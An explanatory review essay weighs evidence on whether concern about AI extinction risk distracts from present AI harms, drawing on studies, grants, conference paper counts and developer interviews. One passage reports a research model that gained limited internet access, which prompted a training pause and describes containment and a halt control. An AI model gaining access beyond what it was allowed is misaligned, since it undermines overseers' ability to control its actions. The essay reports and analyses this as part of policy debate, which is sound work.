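1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks. And it leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on AI that does not yet exist.
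2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues test the first premise by asking whether each effect happens, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does the discussion cause it? | Would it distract? |
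|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown, since money could go to both kinds of problem |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly. Academics, politicians and others also signed the extinction statement | Their existing wealth and power explain it better | Lobbying for self-regulation could, but it is common in many industries |
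| Companies talk about future risks | Little evidence. Google withdrew an image generator over inaccurate and biased pictures | Evidence suggests other tactics, such as agreements that stop staff from reporting risks | Possibly, if companies also played down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Doubtful. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | Doubtful. He vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk | In principle |

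They also reject the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum and concern about one AI risk may increase concern about others. They accept that some distraction could occur in practice. For instance, a regulator focused on present harms might prioritize removing bias from training data, which may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Overall, they judge the claims to be "largely unsupported".

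Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. He therefore has a stake in the outcome, though readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

Swoboda and colleagues' verdict is reasonable for the argument as they state it, although some of their evidence is thin. A single withdrawn product is weak evidence of how companies usually talk, and one governor's decisions are weak evidence of how politicians in general behave. Their version of the argument is also easier to defeat because it requires all four effects, when any one of them would be enough for a critic if it were large enough. None of the four concerns researchers, the group described as distracted in the 2016 standfirst, so the original version of the claim is left largely unanswered.

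### How small a risk deserves attention

Some replies grant that attention is limited but argue that existential risk should still get a share of it. The philosopher Huw Price, whom Baum lists among the futurists, makes this case against the *Nature* editorial. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) starts from the safety engineering rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

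Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned that seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a better standard for AI. He treats even that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

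A short calculation shows the force of this. The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill:

- On the engineers' estimate, a shuttle launch had an expected loss of 7 × 1/100, or 0.07 lives.
- A 1-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected loss of 800 lives.
- The chance of extinction would have to fall to about 1 in 114 billion before its expected loss matched that of one shuttle launch.

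One objection to this is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general, and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks the worry is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people actually claim are "very far from tiny".

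Price's critics would dispute those probabilities. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and compare it to an asteroid strike, on which governments spend little. The comparison holds only if the two probabilities are similarly low, which is the point in dispute. Loi and colleagues object that the figures come from polls of experts about something that has never happened, so they are personal judgements, not observed frequencies. That is true, but Price answers that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people who must decide have to use the estimates they have. Both groups also object to calculations that multiply a small chance by an infinite or nearly infinite loss. The calculation above avoids this because it counts only people alive today.

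The principle is weaker as a guide to how much attention a risk should get. Expected loss measures the size of a problem, but a funder also needs to know what work on it would achieve. If research could cut a 1-in-10-million risk of extinction by a tenth, it would save 80 lives in expectation. If nobody yet knows how to reduce the risk, the research may save none. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had this in mind when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Price's argument is therefore effective against the *Nature* editorial, which dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", but much less so against Richards and colleagues, who accept some research on extinction and object only to giving it priority.

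### Four questions instead of two camps

Prunkl and Whittlestone think the split between "near-term" and "long-term" has caused confusion because people use the terms to mean four different things. The table applies their four dimensions to predictive policing as Chicago practised it and to a machine takeover.

| Dimension | What it asks | Predictive policing | Machine takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
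| Capabilities | Does the problem involve current AI or much more advanced AI? | Current AI, and in Chicago's first version a very simple model | Much more advanced AI |
| Impacts | Are the effects immediate or far in the future? | Immediate police contact and arrests, with possible effects on inequality for decades | Probably later, and permanent |
| Certainty | How well do people understand the problem? | Fairly well, though the reasons for Chicago's failure are disputed | Poorly, and experts disagree widely |
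| Extremity | How large is the harm? | Serious for the people targeted, but limited in scale | Everyone alive, and future generations |

Each dimension is a spectrum, and the impacts of predictive policing range from immediate to long-term. It can lead to a wrongful arrest today, and decades of arrests based on skewed data could permanently change a neighbourhood. Prunkl and Whittlestone say that researchers may neglect the lasting effects of current AI because these effects fit neither camp's idea of its subject.

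In their claim about method, Crawford and Calo asked for research on the long-term impacts of current AI capabilities. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite them as members of the near-term camp, but most of Crawford and Calo's commentary concerns this kind of research, which the division into near-term and long-term camps obscures.

The four dimensions clarify the disagreement but don't resolve it. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the main tension is between certainty and extremity, since the best-understood problems are rarely the largest. People who put the worst-off first will weigh the two differently from people who want to prevent the greatest possible loss.

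### Shared causes and shared remedies

Other writers deny that near- and long-term concerns about AI compete as much as the distraction claim requires. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it is a mistake to see them as disconnected, partly because decisions about a technology today can limit later choices.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, trace such connections without assuming that anyone will build AGI. They define a risk factor as something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. They argue that current AI could also be a risk factor, by shifting power between states, companies and citizens and by damaging the information people rely on. For instance, rivalry over AI could make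 the United States and China less willing to cooperate on safety and more likely to fight.

These pathways are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much any of them adds to the risk. The approach also has a drawback for people who care about present harms. If biased policing matters because it might contribute to a catastrophe, it will get lower priority whenever that connection looks weak, even though it harms the people wrongly arrested just as much.

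In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) avoid this problem by proposing cooperation that doesn't require anyone to change their reasons. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about principles agree on a particular decision. For example, two groups could support the same treaty limiting military AI, one because of the civilians such systems could kill now and the other because it fears losing control of more advanced weapons. Stix and Maas also suggest joint work on disinformation, on systems that manipulate people, and on norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

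They acknowledge that such an agreement may collapse when circumstances change, and that it can end in vague principles that commit nobody to anything. It also doesn't help where the remedies conflict, as they do over the open release of models. Shared remedies therefore weaken the distraction claim in some areas of policy but not in others.

In his version of the truce, Baum argues that the more important division is between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who care about its effects on society. He rewrites Crawford's 2016 passage to make "intellectual triumphalism" the distraction. This fits the commentary's remark about AI researchers' enthusiasm better than the standfirst does.

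### Advanced AI is no longer only a thought experiment

In 2016 Crawford and Calo could put machine takeover in the same category as the trolley problem, but that has become much harder to do. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, using a working control similar to the "red button" that Crawford and Calo listed under corporate compliance.

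Keeping advanced models contained is now a practical problem, serious enough for a leading company to pause training of its most capable models for eleven days. The model involved gained only limited internet access, which is far from taking over the world, and the incident doesn't establish how likely extinction is. But the model existed and had not been deployed, so it doesn't fit under either "real risks" or "fears about the future."

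Some critics who put present institutions first now address long-term risks too. AlgorithmWatch says it takes these risks seriously but objects to treating AGI as inevitable and as the only question that matters. Loi and colleagues argue that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. They would rather build institutions "capable of facing whatever future arrives" than plan for one particular machine.

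Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

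Neither position depends on dismissing advanced AI as fantasy, so both are harder to answer than the 2023 editorial. The remaining disagreement is about what resilience can do. Strong institutions can limit the damage from an accident and help a society recover, and they may stop a small failure from becoming a large one. But an existential catastrophe by definition allows no recovery, so anyone who thinks a single failure of control could cause one will still want separate work on prevention.

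## What the evidence shows about diverted attention and neglected research

For years, people on both sides argued without data about whether fear of the future diverts attention from present harms. The most direct test so far is Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which studied the public, whereas the 2016 standfirst described researchers as distracted. Hoes and Gilardi cite Crawford and Calo's commentary as a source of the worry, which they call the "distraction hypothesis".

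### What headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

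Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, participants who had just read about it should rate immediate harms lower than the control group. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on each rating. The adjusted P-value accounts for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

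| Rating | Scale | First result | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 in Study 1 (P below 0.01) | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 in Study 1 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 in Study 2 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 in Study 2 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

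The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. In Study 1, reading about extinction even led people to rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 did not reproduce it. The figures for that study imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely among Americans. But Study 3 had no British participants, so the fall in Study 2 could still have come from the Britons in that sample.

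A bigger limitation is that participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, without having to choose among them as editors must when they fill a front page. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but in the article they test the distraction hypothesis using the ratings. Because they supplied the headlines themselves, they also could not observe whether editors drop stories about biased software to make room for stories about extinction.

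The experiments also measured opinion just after people had read a few headlines, whereas researchers choose their topics in response to grants, jobs, available data and what conferences will accept. So the results are good evidence against the version of the distraction claim about public worry, but very little evidence about the version in *Nature*, which concerns research.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest that extinction doesn't hold the public's attention for long. They belong to advocacy and communications groups that want stricter AI policy, and they take the risk of extinction seriously. When they tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children did best. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the pause letter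 and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI.

Around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so low search numbers don't mean indifference. But people searched for regulation in response to a present harm. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners who fear catastrophe to talk about everyday harms, which is nearly the opposite of what the distraction claim would predict.

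### Grants, laws and company rules

Institutions could still be distracted, because their budgets and agendas are limited. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

Foundation grants from 2023 give an early indication. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more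 than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, without saying over how long.

Two of the best-known critics of extinction talk kept their funding when such talk became prominent. This rules out a sudden collapse but little else. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and famous organisations may do well while obscure ones struggle. The figures also don't show what the critics would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

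The evidence from governments in the same months is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of advanced models. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing international and national processes were better suited to the wider harms. That is a reasonable defence if those processes work, but the summit had a fixed number of sessions, and most of them went to one kind of risk.

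Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that political goals have since shifted much further. They criticize AI safety, which they say treats harm to Black people as outside its subject. Their examples include the laws that California and New York adopted in 2025 for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. They also examine these developers' safety frameworks, which specify the capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards. The frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for discrimination, though Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

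This is good evidence of what companies treat as an emergency, but weaker evidence of diversion. Attention was diverted only if the companies would otherwise have written rules about discrimination, or if legislators dropped a bill on biased software to pass one on catastrophic risk. Counting bills and grants on both subjects over a decade would be a better test than any of these examples.

### Where the papers went

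The original claim was about researchers, and the most useful numbers on them are counts of published papers. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three specialise in ethics and society.

Across the ten conferences, safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 over the same six years, or from 4.6% to 6.0%. The ethics share should have shrunk if safety had expanded by taking researchers away from ethics, so most of the growth in safety must have displaced other kinds of AI research.

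Data from the seven mainstream conferences seem somewhat more favorable to the distraction claim. By 2025, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of their papers, while safety had risen to 6.4%. Ethics researchers were not moving to specialist venues, since the share of ethics papers published at the three specialist conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. But the mainstream conferences nearly tripled in size over the six years, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer ethics papers. Ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety, but paper counts alone are not enough to tell.

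Fear of extinction also probably doesn't explain the topics of the safety papers. Of the 2,182 papers, 72% are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28, or 1.3%, deal mainly with controlling uncooperative AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Some of the interpretability researchers surely had catastrophe in mind, and this count leaves out a lot of safety work that appears as preprints and blog posts. Even so, much of the research in these papers applies to models that people already use.

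All such counts depend heavily on how researchers define "safety". Roytburg and Miller, who also studied papers from 2020 to 2025, found a much more even split. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial, the safety keywords had a false positive rate of 41% and the ethics keywords 56%, so they used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, and 609 matched both.

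Keywords are a poor guide to why someone wrote a paper. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which any engineer might use. "Transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in their own data and found that they had classified only 27% of them as safety. Most of the rest were about the reliability of ordinary systems or about machine learning in general. The two classifications agreed on 81% of the ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller's totals therefore don't show that half of all responsible-AI research is about distant dangers.

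Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that safety and ethics researchers rarely work together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The divide is real but less stark by other measures. About half of these authors had used keywords from both lists. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher were within five co-authorship links of each other 16.9% of the time, which is less than the 21.5% expected by chance but more than the 15.0% for two ethics researchers.

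Roytburg and Miller could have used this network to test the distraction claim directly, because the data record when each person published. If the claim is right, some authors should start in ethics and move to safety as extinction becomes a prominent topic. But Roytburg and Miller pooled each author's papers across all years, so their results can't show whether anyone moved.

Most AI ethics and safety researchers seem to pay little attention to each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far 3,555 ethics and safety papers engaged with the opposite field, and checked a sample by hand. They classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, and 75% of the ethics papers never referred to safety. Open confrontation, which includes the argument that existential threats obscure present harms, appeared in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. The dispute is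 therefore rare in the research literature, despite its heavy newspaper coverage. Ethics researchers were evidently not spending their time arguing about extinction, though they could still have lost funding to a field they never mentioned.

### Who studies systems in use

The same data support the method claim much better. Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence that each abstract described:

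| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Silva and Oduro emphasise the gap between the columns, and ethics research does use evidence from deployed systems six times as often. But such evidence is rare in both columns, appearing in about 220 papers over six years, or roughly one in every 300 that the conferences accepted. Ethics researchers are the people least likely to be distracted by superintelligence, yet 95% of their papers draw on no deployed system. Crawford and Calo noticed the same pattern in 2016, when researchers who rejected the singularity were also content to see untested systems in use.

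The count misses some important work. It covers only abstracts, and doctors, economists and sociologists often publish in venues outside the sample. For example, the sample does not include *Science*, which published a well-known 2019 study that found a health algorithm in real use referred too few Black patients for extra care.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in generative AI research. The team collected 9,439 papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 from five leading companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for high-stakes topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These topics appeared in 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones, after adjusting for how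 many of a paper's authors worked at each institution.

Those percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the 1,178 on safety. They classify papers by subject matter, whether or not anyone studied a system in use, so a laboratory test that mentions clinicians counts as medical. Only 26% of the medical papers were about safety or reliability. The share that studied real deployment is therefore probably lower still. Six corporate and 16 academic papers dealt with behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

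Strauss and colleagues offer several explanations. Companies have little reason to publish research that could hurt sales or help someone sue them. Outsiders who want to do the research can't get the usage logs and incident reports. Strauss and colleagues also blame "x-risk" ideology, which they say led companies, and later universities, to look for danger inside the model instead of in its use. They therefore endorse a version of the distraction claim as well as the method claim.

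Their evidence for the three causes is uneven. The lack of data is easy to verify and would hold back university researchers regardless of their views on superintelligence. As evidence of existential risk's influence, they cite the philosophical origins of alignment research and OpenAI's move away from its early work on deployed systems. But they say OpenAI moved towards profitable products at the same time, and counting papers can't separate the two motives.

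### What developers say about their priorities

Interviews can reveal more about motives. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people at commercial and non-profit AI developers. They also examined 186 reports developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each report and source on how much detail it gave about seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. A source scored 0 on a subject it didn't mention and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand and interpret the result.

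Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 for detail, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues chose their sources. They searched for outside studies that evaluated these subjects, so those studies were bound to have something to report, but they included developers' reports even if they ignored all seven subjects. The scores also measure detail rather than quality. But the developers' average is still low, and only 8% of their reports mentioned data and moderation labour.

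The trend over time is more informative, because it compares developers with their own past. Meta evaluated bias in detail for its early language models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. A supporter of the distraction claim could point out that the drop came just after extinction risk had become a major topic.

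The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave other reasons. One said that, "given the current political climate", bias was "something we downplay". Another said companies kept quiet about the environment because they didn't want to look bad. A third cited a lack of meaningful tests, and a fourth cited a lack of staff to run them.

 

One interviewee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. None of the reasons that Reuel and colleagues quote involves existential risk. Ten interviews can't prove that existential risk played no part, and people may not recognise what shapes their employer's priorities. But the interviews are the most direct evidence available on why developers report so little, and they point to politics, reputation, money and missing methods.

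The lack of methods is also Crawford and Calo's main complaint. Reuel and colleagues write that social impacts have no widely accepted taxonomy, so evaluators have not agreed on what to measure, let alone how. Their survey covers only properties that a developer can often assess before anyone uses the model. It leaves out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, because these depend on where and how people use a system. Crawford and Calo proposed social-systems analysis to study effects of that kind.
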